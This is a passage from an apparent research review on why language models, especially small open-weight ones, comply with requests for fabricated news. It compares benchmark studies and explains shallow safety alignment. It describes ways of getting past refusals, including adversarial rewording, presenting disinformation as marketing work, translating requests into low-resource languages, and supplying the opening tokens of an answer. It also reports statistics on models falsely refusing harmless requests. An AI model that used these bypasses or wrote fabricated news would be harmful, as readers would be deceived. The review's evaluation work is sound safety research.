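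Kaneko and colleagues also contradict themselves about English. They write in the abstract that typical models defended English and US-related topics significantly worse than others, but they report in the body that defences were strongest for US news and generally stronger in English-speaking regions. The body is more reliable because it presents the regional results, and the introduction also gives lower harmfulness scores for English and American news. The abstract's error may come from mistaking a low harmfulness score, which indicates a strong defence, for a sign of a weak one.

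This regional comparison uses harmfulness scores, not compliance rates, so it doesn't show whether models refuse more often in English. Translating other regions' articles and requests into English brought no significant improvement. The English-speaking regions' advantage may therefore come more from the subject of the news than from the language.

### How much size matters

Kaneko and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open-weight families. The next table shows the smaller model's compliance rate minus the larger model's, in percentage points. The paper gives results for adversarial rewording both in its main table and in a breakdown by type of rewording. The last column averages the breakdown.

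| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Fabrication described | Fake news named | Rewording, main table | Rewording, average of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 and 30 | +6.3 | +2.5 | +6.9 | −4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 | +5.2 | +1.7 | +7.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 8 and 70 | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.9 | +1.9 |

In all three families, the smaller model complied only 3 to 6 percentage points more often than the larger one when the request described the fabrication. Qwen3-30B, the larger alternative to Qwen3-4B, still wrote the false article more than 60% of the time.

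The effect of size is also hard to isolate in the Qwen comparison. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3-4B. Yet this family shows the largest gap when the request describes the fabrication. The total number of parameters may matter more than the active number, or Alibaba may have trained the two models differently.

The paper's results don't establish whether size matters under adversarial rewording. The main table and the breakdown should give the same averages, and for seven of the nine models they agree to within about 1.5 points. For Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B, the breakdown gives compliance rates about 10 points higher. The larger models resisted better according to the main table, but in the breakdown the larger Qwen and Llama models complied more often than the smaller ones. The comparison of how many refusals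 each model lost also depends on the main table, though the figures for Qwen3-4B and Claude 4 barely change if the breakdown is used instead.

The gap between open and commercial models is larger than the gap between sizes. With the fabrication described, the three large open models complied 61% to 64% of the time, compared with 47% to 51% for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. The commercial developers don't publish parameter counts, so size may explain some of the difference. They may also have put more work into safety training. Kaneko and colleagues used these models through the companies' own services, so any request blocked by extra screening on the companies' servers would have counted as a refusal by the model.

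Small models are worse at refusing to write fabricated news, but most of their compliance isn't unique to them. If Qwen3-4B had refused as often as Claude 4, it would still have written nearly half of the articles.

McCutcheon and Brogly's results add little to this comparison because almost every model complied almost every time. Their three largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, never refused in 6,000 requests, while Llama 3.2 3B refused ten times, more than any other model. Ten refusals are too few to suggest that smaller models are safer, but the results make it hard to argue that going from 3 to 14 billion parameters is enough to produce refusals.

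### Results for other models and other false stories

In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues asked ten models for six articles on each of 20 documented false stories, or 120 articles per model. None of the three models with under 8 billion parameters ever refused. Human readers also found no disclaimers in the articles from OpenAI's GPT-3 Babbage (1.3 billion parameters) and GPT-3 Curie (6.7 billion), neither of which was open-weight. The researchers used GPT-4 instead of human readers to check Mistral 7B's articles, and found three disclaimers.

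Larger models in the study varied widely in how often they refused. Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) refused 42 of its 120 requests by GPT-4's count, and Falcon (40 billion) refused 35 by the human count. But the largest GPT-3 (175 billion) never refused. Training a model to refuse such requests evidently mattered more than its size.

The study also shows how a commercial model's behaviour can change. In a preliminary round in March 2023, ChatGPT refused or added a disclaimer in 25 of 120 answers. In the final round later that year, the human readers counted 15 such answers. A downloaded model doesn't change unless someone alters it, so a test of an open-weight release stays valid for that release.

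In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) asked six models for articles based on six of the same 20 stories and aimed at groups such as parents, students or European conservatives. Each model received 378 requests, a third of which named no target group. The smallest open-weight model tested, Mistral Nemo, has 12 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, refused 66% of its requests. According to the LLM judge, no other model refused more than 7%, and GPT-4o refused about 1%.

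Models refused less often when the request named a target group. Zugecova and colleagues report refusal rates of 5.2% with no group, 4.5% with only the group's name and 3.5% with a detailed description. These figures appear to be shares of all 2,268 articles, though each version of the request accounts for only a third of them. The rates within each version would then be about 15.6%, 13.5% and 10.5%. They also report that Gemma refused 152 of 378 requests, but that count seems to cover only the 252 requests that named a group. If so, Gemma refused about 77% of requests without a target group and 60% of those with one. Zugecova and colleagues caution that something else, such as prompt length, could explain the difference.

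Unlike Gemma 2, Gemma 3 never refused a headline request from McCutcheon and Brogly, at either 4 or 12 billion parameters. Google may have changed its safety training between generations, and both Gemma 3 models are smaller than the Gemma 2 model tested. The requests also differed a great deal. Gemma 2 was asked to support particular claims, for example that the Bucha massacre was staged, while Gemma 3 could choose any subject and was told in a system message that the result was fictional.

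In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues studied how false claims spread among language model agents that exchange messages, keep notes and search a simulated web. In each trial, one agent had to promote a false claim by writing posts of 200 to 300 words supporting it. Each of ten models played this role for all 540 claims. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B never refused to write the opening post, and neither did GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times and Claude Opus 5 refused three times.

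The claims were mostly much milder than the false stories in the other studies. All concern invented people, products or other things, and none of the eight subject areas is politics or health. One claim adds a seventh member to the pop group IVE, and another credits Xiaomi with a wristband it never made. A policy might reasonably block the false product announcement, since it names a real company and could mislead buyers, but blocking a story about an imaginary singer matters less. Claude 4 refused about half of Kaneko and colleagues' requests that described the fabrication, while Claude Opus 5 refused under 1% of the requests for these milder claims. The difference probably reflects the requests more than the models.

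The instructions also told the promoter to treat the claim as true and never mentioned that it was false. A model with no record of the wristband might have written the post as it would an advertisement for a real one. However, Yu and colleagues also asked the models about each claim directly, without any articles or messages from other agents. Qwen3-8B accepted only 22 of the 540, so it wrote persuasive posts for 518 claims that it rejected or marked as uncertain when asked about them.

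### Why the words "fake news" mattered in only one study

Five of McCutcheon and Brogly's six prompts asked for something "fake", and the other asked for something "fictional" that could be mistaken for real news. The models almost never refused. When Kaneko and colleagues named fake news outright, the small models refused about 80% of the time or more. Differences between models can't fully explain the gap, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It complied with 1,999 of 2,000 requests in McCutcheon and Brogly's study and 20.3% in Kaneko and colleagues'.

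| Difference in design | McCutcheon and Brogly | Kaneko and colleagues, fake news named |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Calls the headlines fictional and asks for nothing else | None described |
| Text requested | A headline | A full article |
| Subject | Left to the model | A real news report |
| Purpose stated | None beyond the style of headline | A financial, political, social or psychological goal |
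| Language | English | 22 languages |
| Refusals identified by | Stock phrases | Three LLM judges |

Phrase matching is unlikely to be the main reason, because it would have had to miss about 1,600 refusals by Llama 3.1 8B for the two results to match. So many missed refusals would probably have shown up in McCutcheon and Brogly's lists of each model's most frequent words. Language is also an unlikely explanation. If models are better defended in English, as the body of Kaneko and colleagues' paper suggests, an English-only test should have produced more refusals, not fewer.

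The system message is a more likely explanation, because it described the headlines as fictional and so gave "fake" an innocent meaning. Writing a headline is also a much smaller task than writing an article, and the training data may have included many joke headlines. Compression could also have contributed, since programs for running models at home usually download a compressed copy, but it would be surprising if that alone removed nearly every refusal.

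Kaneko and colleagues also tried three simpler prompts from earlier research. One asks only for a piece of news. The other two ask outright for misinformation, either on a broad subject or based on a supplied news report. The paper gives only the difference between each prompt's compliance rate and the rate under adversarial rewording, but subtracting those differences from the main table's figures gives approximate rates.

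| Request | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A piece of news, with no mention of falsehood | 61% | 62% |
| Misinformation on a broad subject | 59% | 60% |
| Misinformation based on a supplied report | 57% | 58% |
| False article with a stated goal, not called fake news | 69% | 66% |
| False article with a stated goal, called fake news | 19% | 20% |

In these figures, asking for misinformation by name lowered compliance by only 1 to 4 points compared with asking for ordinary news. McCutcheon and Brogly found a similar result, although Kaneko and colleagues describe no system message calling the output fictional. Compliance fell sharply only when a request both asked for misinformation by name and stated a harmful goal. With only one of the two, compliance stayed near 60% or higher.

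This suggests that the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A small model may refuse when a request contains several signs of bad intent, but the word "fake" alone may have little effect. The exact wording of the instruction may also matter. Kaneko and colleagues' appendix includes most of their adversarial rewordings but not the sentence that names fake news, which could be more forceful than the older prompts.

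The approximate rates may be unreliable, however. A request for a piece of news contains nothing to refuse, so a compliance rate of about 61% is suspiciously low. The models may have replied that they had no access to current events, or asked what the news should be about, and the judges may have counted those answers as refusals. If so, they may have miscounted some responses to the misinformation requests in the same way. The rates also depend on the main table's results for adversarial rewording, which agree with the breakdown for the two small models shown here but are harder to rely on because of discrepancies elsewhere in the paper.

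An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B could settle most of this. A researcher would take 200 real news reports in English and write requests that vary four things independently:

- whether the request calls the result fake news
- whether it states a harmful goal
- whether a system message calls the output fictional
- whether it asks for a headline or an article

That makes 16 combinations and 3,200 answers. The same copy of the model would produce all the answers, and the same judge, checked against human readers, would assess them. At the speeds McCutcheon and Brogly measured, generating the 1,600 articles would take a little over three hours. Leaving the subject open, as they did, would need a separate set of requests because there would be no report to alter.

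If the combination of label and goal causes refusals, compliance should fall to around 20% only when both are present. If the system message matters most, adding it to requests with both should raise compliance again. If length causes refusals, the model should write the headlines but refuse the matching articles. With 200 requests in each combination, a measured rate of 20% would have a confidence interval of about 15% to 26%, which is narrow enough to detect effects of this size.

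An even simpler first step would be to rerun McCutcheon and Brogly's six prompts without the system message. On their computer, Llama 3.1 8B would produce another 2,000 headlines in about eight minutes. The same test would be worth running on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3, since none of these five studies included them.

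## Why requests for fabricated news often fail to trigger a refusal

Four things could explain why a model that refuses other harmful requests will write a fake news story. Its safety training may have included too few requests for fake news. It may have learned to refuse when it sees alarming words, which a request for a headline doesn't need to contain. The request may look like ordinary writing work, which developers train models to do well. Or the model may fail to recognise that the story is false. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different behaviour and need different fixes.

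### Too few examples in the safety data

A shortage of fake news examples in safety datasets does not seem to be the main cause. Publicly available safety datasets contain about twelve times as many items on toxicity or social bias as on fake news, yet when Kaneko and colleagues had their fake news requests rewritten to ask for toxic or biased content, compliance differed by only about 2 to 5 percentage points.

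Even the direction of that difference is uncertain, because their explanation of the minus signs contradicts their conclusion that models refused the toxic and biased versions more often. If the explanation is correct, models defend better against fake news than against toxicity, and there is no weaker defence against fake news for the shortage to explain. The conclusion is more likely to be correct, since other studies also find weak defences against misinformation.

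If the conclusion is correct and the comparison used the standard requests, as seems likely, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 62% of the toxic versions and 66% of the originals. Twelve times as much data would then have made a difference of about four percentage points. For two of the three small models, one of the two differences wasn't statistically significant.

A much larger gap appears in another dataset. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into dozens of languages and varied the details, producing about 174,000 versions. The table shows how often models gave an unsafe answer in three of the six categories. Apertus is a family of open multilingual models from Switzerland.

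| Model | Misinformation | Cybercrime | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 25.1% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 11.6% | 24.9% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 17.0% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Every model gave unsafe answers more often on misinformation than on harassment. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, also found that six models usually resisted requests for harassment but not for misinformation or cybercrime. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) reports that most models that handle both images and text refused to produce toxic language but complied with requests for false or misleading information.

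These results show that misinformation is a weak spot, but not that missing data caused it, because the requests differ in too many other ways. One misinformation request in HarmBench asks for a Twitter thread claiming that vaccines cause autism, while one harassment request asks for a sexist email about a colleague. The harassment request is openly offensive, whatever the training data contained. When Kaneko and colleagues kept the underlying news report the same and changed only the kind of harm, the gap nearly disappeared. They tested different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of the larger gap comes from how the requests look. The 174,000 versions also come from only 34 misinformation requests and 19 harassment requests.

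One could object that we should expect a small gap even if coverage matters a great deal, because a model may need only a few hundred examples to learn to refuse, after which more add little. The Portuguese model Manacá learned to refuse from 465 harmful requests, and BeaverTails alone has 870 items related to fake news. On this view, the problem is the kind of examples rather than their number. AdvBench includes a request that asks outright for a fake news article about a political candidate, and training on such requests may teach a model to refuse only when the request says the article is fake.

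A developer could test whether the failure comes from poor coverage of fabricated news in the refusal training data by training three copies of one base model on the same number of refusals. One copy would get no examples of requests for fabricated news, another would get requests that name it, and the third would get requests that only describe it. If all three complied about equally often with new requests for fabricated news, the developer could rule out coverage as an important cause.

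### Reacting to alarming words

Models respond to individual words, sometimes even when the words have nothing to do with the request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open-weight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 4 E2B. They took 130 harmful requests that all eight had answered and added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each. Every model's refusal rate rose, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

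The researchers also asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat, to name the word that had been inserted by accident. Even where it could do so reliably, adding the word at the end raised its refusal rate by 33 points. The model therefore had the information it needed to discount the word but did not fully do so.

Alarming words cause refusals of harmless requests too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in a harmless request with a milder synonym, refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word changed refusals by only 1 to 5 points. Milder wording with the same meaning also lowered refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points, although no such wording existed for about a quarter of those requests.

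That study doesn't show that safety training creates the sensitivity, as its limitations section acknowledges. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers to 256 harmful questions. Most of the answers explained what was wrong without explicitly refusing. But in each run, the answers to about 51 questions containing one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal", also included a refusal statement. Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word, while its behaviour on other harmless questions hardly changed. About fifty examples were evidently enough to teach a model to associate a word with refusing.

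Words that aren't hostile can trigger refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how nine models responded when asked to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language, a useful task. Refusals were most frequent on a dataset with many names of ethnic, religious and other social groups, where the highest rate for any model was 32.5%. The names probably made the requests look more harmful than they were.

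However, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing alarming words from harmful requests left one model's refusal rate at 100% and lowered another's only from 66% to 59%. Models therefore respond to more than vocabulary. Words may matter most for borderline requests, which would reconcile these results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who inserted their words into requests that the models didn't consistently refuse. Requests for fabricated news are also borderline, because models refuse some and comply with others.

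This would explain why the small models that Kaneko and colleagues tested complied with about two-thirds of requests that described a fabrication but no more than a fifth of those that also called it fake news. However, the label may also indicate the user's purpose. A request to invent details that contradict a report could be a writing exercise, while a request for fake news more strongly suggests that someone will try to deceive readers. A model that refused only the second might be responding sensibly to that difference. To separate these explanations, a researcher could state the purpose in neutral language, for example by adding that readers should take the article for a real report. If compliance stayed high, the vocabulary would be the more likely cause of the refusals.

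McCutcheon and Brogly's headlines also fit this explanation poorly, because most of their prompts contained the word "fake" and almost none caused a refusal. Perhaps "fake" does little to push a model towards refusing. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words by how far each one pushed Qwen3.5-4B towards refusing, and the highest scores went to sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes. Even "bomb" ranked only at the 70th percentile when they measured its effect on clearly harmless requests. They have released their word lists, which cover only English, so anyone could look up "fake", "hoax" and "propaganda".

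### Looking like ordinary work

Developers train models to write good articles, stories, advertisements and summaries. A request for a false report about a local bank has nearly the same form as a request for a true one. The example that Kaneko and colleagues print, about the Leinster rugby team, begins with an ordinary request for a news article based on a supplied text. Training rewards the model for completing such requests in thousands of examples, and for declining them in perhaps a few.

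In a September 2025 article for The Conversation, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney reported that a commercial model refused when they asked it directly for disinformation about Australian political parties. When they presented the same task as routine marketing work, the model wrote a whole campaign that falsely described the Labor Party's pension policy as a kind of inheritance tax, with separate posts for each social media platform.

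The account is suggestive, but it is limited evidence. Tian and Rizoiu hadn't published the experiments in a peer-reviewed journal, and the article names no model and gives no refusal rates. They didn't report testing a small model. They also described a model that refused and then complied, while the small models in the headline study almost never refused. Both failures could occur because the requests resemble ordinary work, but this account is direct evidence only for the first.

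The category results from Neuwinger and colleagues offer some broader support. In their finer breakdown of the requests, misuse of code and misinformation were among the categories with the most unsafe answers. Apertus 8B, for example, gave unsafe answers to 26.3% of the misinformation requests and 10.4% of those for harmful code, but only 2.0% of those about violent crimes. Programming and writing are two of the main uses of these models, so instruction training presumably rewards both heavily, whereas few people have an everyday reason to ask for help with a violent crime.

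Models may comply with requests for code and articles because these requests resemble familiar tasks, or because they tend to contain fewer alarming words. Most existing results fit both explanations equally well. A researcher could test them by keeping a false claim and its wording fixed while asking for it as a news article, a product description and a row in a table. If resemblance to familiar writing tasks matters, models should comply more often with the first two requests than with the third. If only the words matter, the form should make little difference.

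### Failing to recognise that the story is false

A model can't refuse a story for being false unless something in the model detects that the story is false. Kaneko and colleagues tested whether models could detect their own fake news. They paired each fabricated article with the real report it came from, showed the model one article at a time and asked whether that article contained false information.

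They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of articles labelled fake that really were fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the model caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random guessing scores 50 on a 0–100 scale. Qwen3-4B scored 57.6, which is only slightly better.

The researchers then looked inside the six open-weight models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Kaneko and colleagues averaged these lists over all the tokens in an article to get a single list, z, and trained a linear probe to classify it:

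ŷ = σ(w · z + b)

The probe multiplies each number in z by a weight from the list w, sums the results and a constant b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability that the article is fake. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. If such a simple formula can separate fake articles from real ones, the hidden states must contain something that distinguishes them. The final prediction combined the results from all the layers.

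| Model | F1 when asked | F1 with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.0 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | not tested |
| Claude 4 | 66.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 | 65.1 | not tested |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that models internally recognise falsehoods better than their answers suggest. That may be true, but the probe could also score well by detecting writing style, without any information about whether the events happened. A language model wrote every fake article, while the real ones came from news outlets. The requests also told the models to provoke strong reactions, so the fakes probably had a more dramatic tone.

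The comparison is also uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples, which made up 60% of the data, while the researchers simply asked the language model for its verdict. A person who had studied thousands of labelled articles would also do better than someone seeing one for the first time. The F1 scores are hard to interpret too, because it is unclear whether they cover only the fake class or average the fake and real classes. If they cover only the fake class, a model that called every article fake would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, giving it a score of 66.7, which is higher than every score in the "when asked" column except GPT-5's. If they average the two classes, the same model would score only 33.3.

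A better test would have the same model paraphrase the true report and then write a false one of the same length and tone. If a probe could still distinguish them, style would be a much less likely explanation.

Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't explain most of the compliance, because Kaneko and colleagues' requests explicitly ask for invented details that contradict the source. These requests make it clear that the result will be false, so the model doesn't need to check any facts. The promotional posts that Yu and colleagues collected also support this, since Qwen3-8B wrote them even for claims that it didn't accept when asked directly. Failing to recognise a falsehood probably matters mainly when the user presents a false claim as true, such as a wrong polling date.

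Detecting that a story is false is also different from detecting that writing it is harmful, and a model may do both and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined hidden states in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, just before the answer begins, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. When the models answered a harmful request, their hidden states at the last token of the request still mostly resembled those for other harmful requests.

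The researchers also changed the hidden states directly. When they pushed the states for a harmless request in the "harmful" direction and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, it tended to answer yes. Pushing in the "refusal" direction tended to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. This is better evidence than the grouping alone because it shows that the two directions affect the output differently.

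Zhao and colleagues used general harmful requests, so we don't know whether a model represents a request for a fake headline as harmful in the same way. They also found that the "harmful" direction varied with the kind of harm. Repeating the analysis on requests for fabricated news would help show what the developer needs to fix. If these requests grouped with the harmless ones, the developer would need to teach the model that they are harmful. If they grouped with the harmful ones, the model would already represent the harm, and the developer would need to connect that representation to a refusal.

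### When refusals don't carry over between languages

Developers write most safety data in English, so a model may fail to refuse in another language because it has seen few refusals in that language. Atil and colleagues gave six models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in ten languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the plain requests in five of those languages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
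|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers about eight times as often in Telugu as in English. Across the models and languages, unsafe answers were less common where a model's general accuracy in the language was higher (correlation −0.70). This suggests that a model can be proficient enough in a language to write a harmful answer but not proficient enough for its English refusal training to carry over.

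English isn't always the safest language, though. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the original English requests but only 5.3% of the translated versions. Olmo 3.1 32B gave none in English but did so for 13.7% of the translated versions. The translated versions also had different details filled in, so language may not account for the whole change.

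Refusals can carry over to new languages when the training data is varied enough. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages. Unsafe answers decreased nearly as much in languages outside the training data as in those 44. This result is more encouraging than that of the Arabic study, where training in standard written Arabic helped only a little when the prompts used Latin letters.

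Adding local details to a request can change whether a model refuses it. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic details in some requests with real local groups, institutions and events, and kept the rest of the wording the same. The local and generic versions produced unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that did so in at least one version did so in both. A developer who checks that a model won't invent a scandal about a famous bank therefore can't assume that it will refuse the same story about a regional one.

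But language can't be the main reason small models write fabricated news. McCutcheon and Brogly's prompts were all in English, and the models complied with nearly every one. Translating Kaneko and colleagues' requests into English didn't significantly change how harmful the resulting articles were. Weak ability in a language seems to worsen a problem that already exists in English.

### Which causes are specific to small models

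Thin coverage in the public datasets affects models of any size trained on them. The gap between fake news and the other harms was also no wider in small models, at about 5 points for GPT-5 and 2 to 3 points for Qwen3-4B.

Sensitivity to alarming words isn't specific to small models either. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models and found that replacing the most alarming word in harmless requests had the largest effect on the biggest model, Qwen3.5-27B. In Kaneko and colleagues' benchmark, calling the article fake news cut the compliance of the six larger models by 36 to 50 percentage points, not much less than the 45 to 52 points for the three small ones.

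Large and commercial models can also mistake disinformation for ordinary work. The model in the Sydney account was commercial. Eight of the ten models that Yu and colleagues tested, including a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, never refused to write a post promoting a false claim.

Small models are somewhat worse at recognising falsehoods. When asked directly, the smaller model in each of the three open-weight families scored 1.6 to 3.5 points below the larger one, and all three scored below the commercial models. But this can't explain much of their compliance when the user asks for invented details.

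The language of the request is the cause most closely tied to model size, but the pattern is uneven. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers far more often than the 70-billion-parameter version in Turkish and Bengali, but the two did equally badly in Telugu, and the larger one did worse in English. Small models also tend to refuse more harmless requests for the same gain in safety, which makes the problem harder to fix but does not cause it. A larger model trained on the same data would therefore probably write most of the same false stories, at least in English.

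## Why refusals that do exist are easily lost

A common explanation for why models lose learned refusals is that safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and later papers on the subject mostly start from their results.

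### A few words are enough

Trained refusals tend to start with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of answers from Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma began with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues then tested the base versions of the two models, which have had no safety training. They supplied the first words of a refusal, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

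| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their answers were made to start with the longest phrase, "I apologize, but I cannot", the base models gave harmful answers about as rarely as the safety-trained models did with no phrase supplied (0% of instructions for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma). People who write those words nearly always go on to decline, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. "I apologize" alone works less well, perhaps because people also apologize before helping.

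A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its responses. The experiment doesn't prove that real safety training changes only those tokens, so Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token.

### Where the training changed the model

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At position k in an answer it is

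D(k) = Σ P(v) × ln[P(v) / P_base(v)]

P(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives to token v at that position, and P_base(v) is the base model's probability for the same token after the same preceding text. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two models give every token the same probability, D(k) is 0.

Suppose a safety-trained model opens with a refusal 96% of the time, about as often as Llama-2-7B-Chat did, and its base model does so 5% of the time (an invented figure). If we treat the opening as a simple choice between refusing and not refusing, the divergence is

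0.96 × ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.95) ≈ 2.7 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Thirty tokens into a fake article, the safety-trained model might give some next word a probability of 55% and the base model 50%. The divergence there is

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005 nats

The difference at the opening is more than 500 times as large.

Qi and colleagues measured how far the safety-trained Llama and Gemma models diverged from their base models along harmful answers to all 330 instructions. For both, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once an answer had begun without a refusal, the safety-trained models behaved much more like their base models, and their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. This would also explain why sampling settings matter, because if the refusal depends on a few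 early tokens, random sampling can miss it. Howard and colleagues saw something similar when repeated sampling produced answers to prompts that a model had refused at first.

Some of the early difference in the token-by-token comparison may come from ordinary instruction training rather than from training to refuse, because the released models had been through both and the base models neither. Measuring the same divergence on harmless requests would give a baseline. The experiment with supplied openings doesn't have this problem.

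### Why training allows the shortcut

In SFT, every example refusal declines from the first word. As Qi and colleagues point out, nobody writes a training answer that delivers half a fake article and then declines to continue, so the training data contain no examples of what to do thirty tokens into one.

The model also learns less from the later words of a refusal. A model assigns each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. SFT pushes up the score of a training token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, 1 − p is 0.95. If a later word already has a probability of 0.99 because the refusal is well under way, 1 − p is only 0.01.

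Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens of an answer, provided that the training steps are small enough. They assume that a base model becomes almost certain of each next token once an answer has settled into a refusal or a harmful reply.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements fit their assumption only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, which they defend as high for open-ended text. At that probability the force is also 0.5, about half of what the first word gets in the example above. They acknowledge that the data support a softer version of the assumption. Some of the remaining force probably goes into the wording of refusals, such as choosing "assist" over "help", which doesn't make the model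 safer.

Preference training can have the same problem, even though it penalises bad answers as well as rewarding good ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. But once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would come after one. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves a related result, that the training signal concentrates on the positions where an answer's harmfulness is decided and vanishes beyond them. In a false report about a bank, those positions may all be in the first sentence.

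Qi and colleagues' explanation of RLHF doesn't fully apply to DPO, because DPO is usually given a complete harmful answer to move away from. But DPO can still take the shortcut of changing mainly the first few tokens, because its margin adds up the changes in log-probability over the whole answer. Lowering the log-probability of a fake article's first token by 10 counts as much as lowering that of each of a hundred tokens by 0.1. The data may also favour changing the early tokens, since a different team, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what separates preferred from rejected answers is often concentrated there.

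### What later work confirms and corrects

The pattern has held up even in models that don't write from left to right. *A2D* (2025) examined LLaDA, a family of diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of an answer in various orders. Whichever order the researchers used, the divergence between the safety-trained and base versions was high in the earliest steps and soon faded. This suggests that shallow alignment concerns the first decisions a model makes about an answer, which in most models are its first words.

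But preference training also affects the tokens after the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much this training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, standard training lowered it by 3.3 on average. If the logarithms are natural, a typical token there became about 27 times less likely.

Even with this reduction, the model might still write the article. The measure tracks one exact wording, and the lost probability may go to a synonym that continues the same false story. The reduction may also have been too small. A staged version of the training lowered the log-probability by 9.0 over the same positions and resisted attacks better.

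The depth also depends on what the developer trains the model to write. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before deciding, and the divergence peaked around the decision rather than at the first token. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that the divergence stayed high throughout the answer after training on reasoning. Each result comes from the paper proposing the remedy, but both suggest that shallowness comes from the usual training data and objectives and isn't a fixed property of language models.

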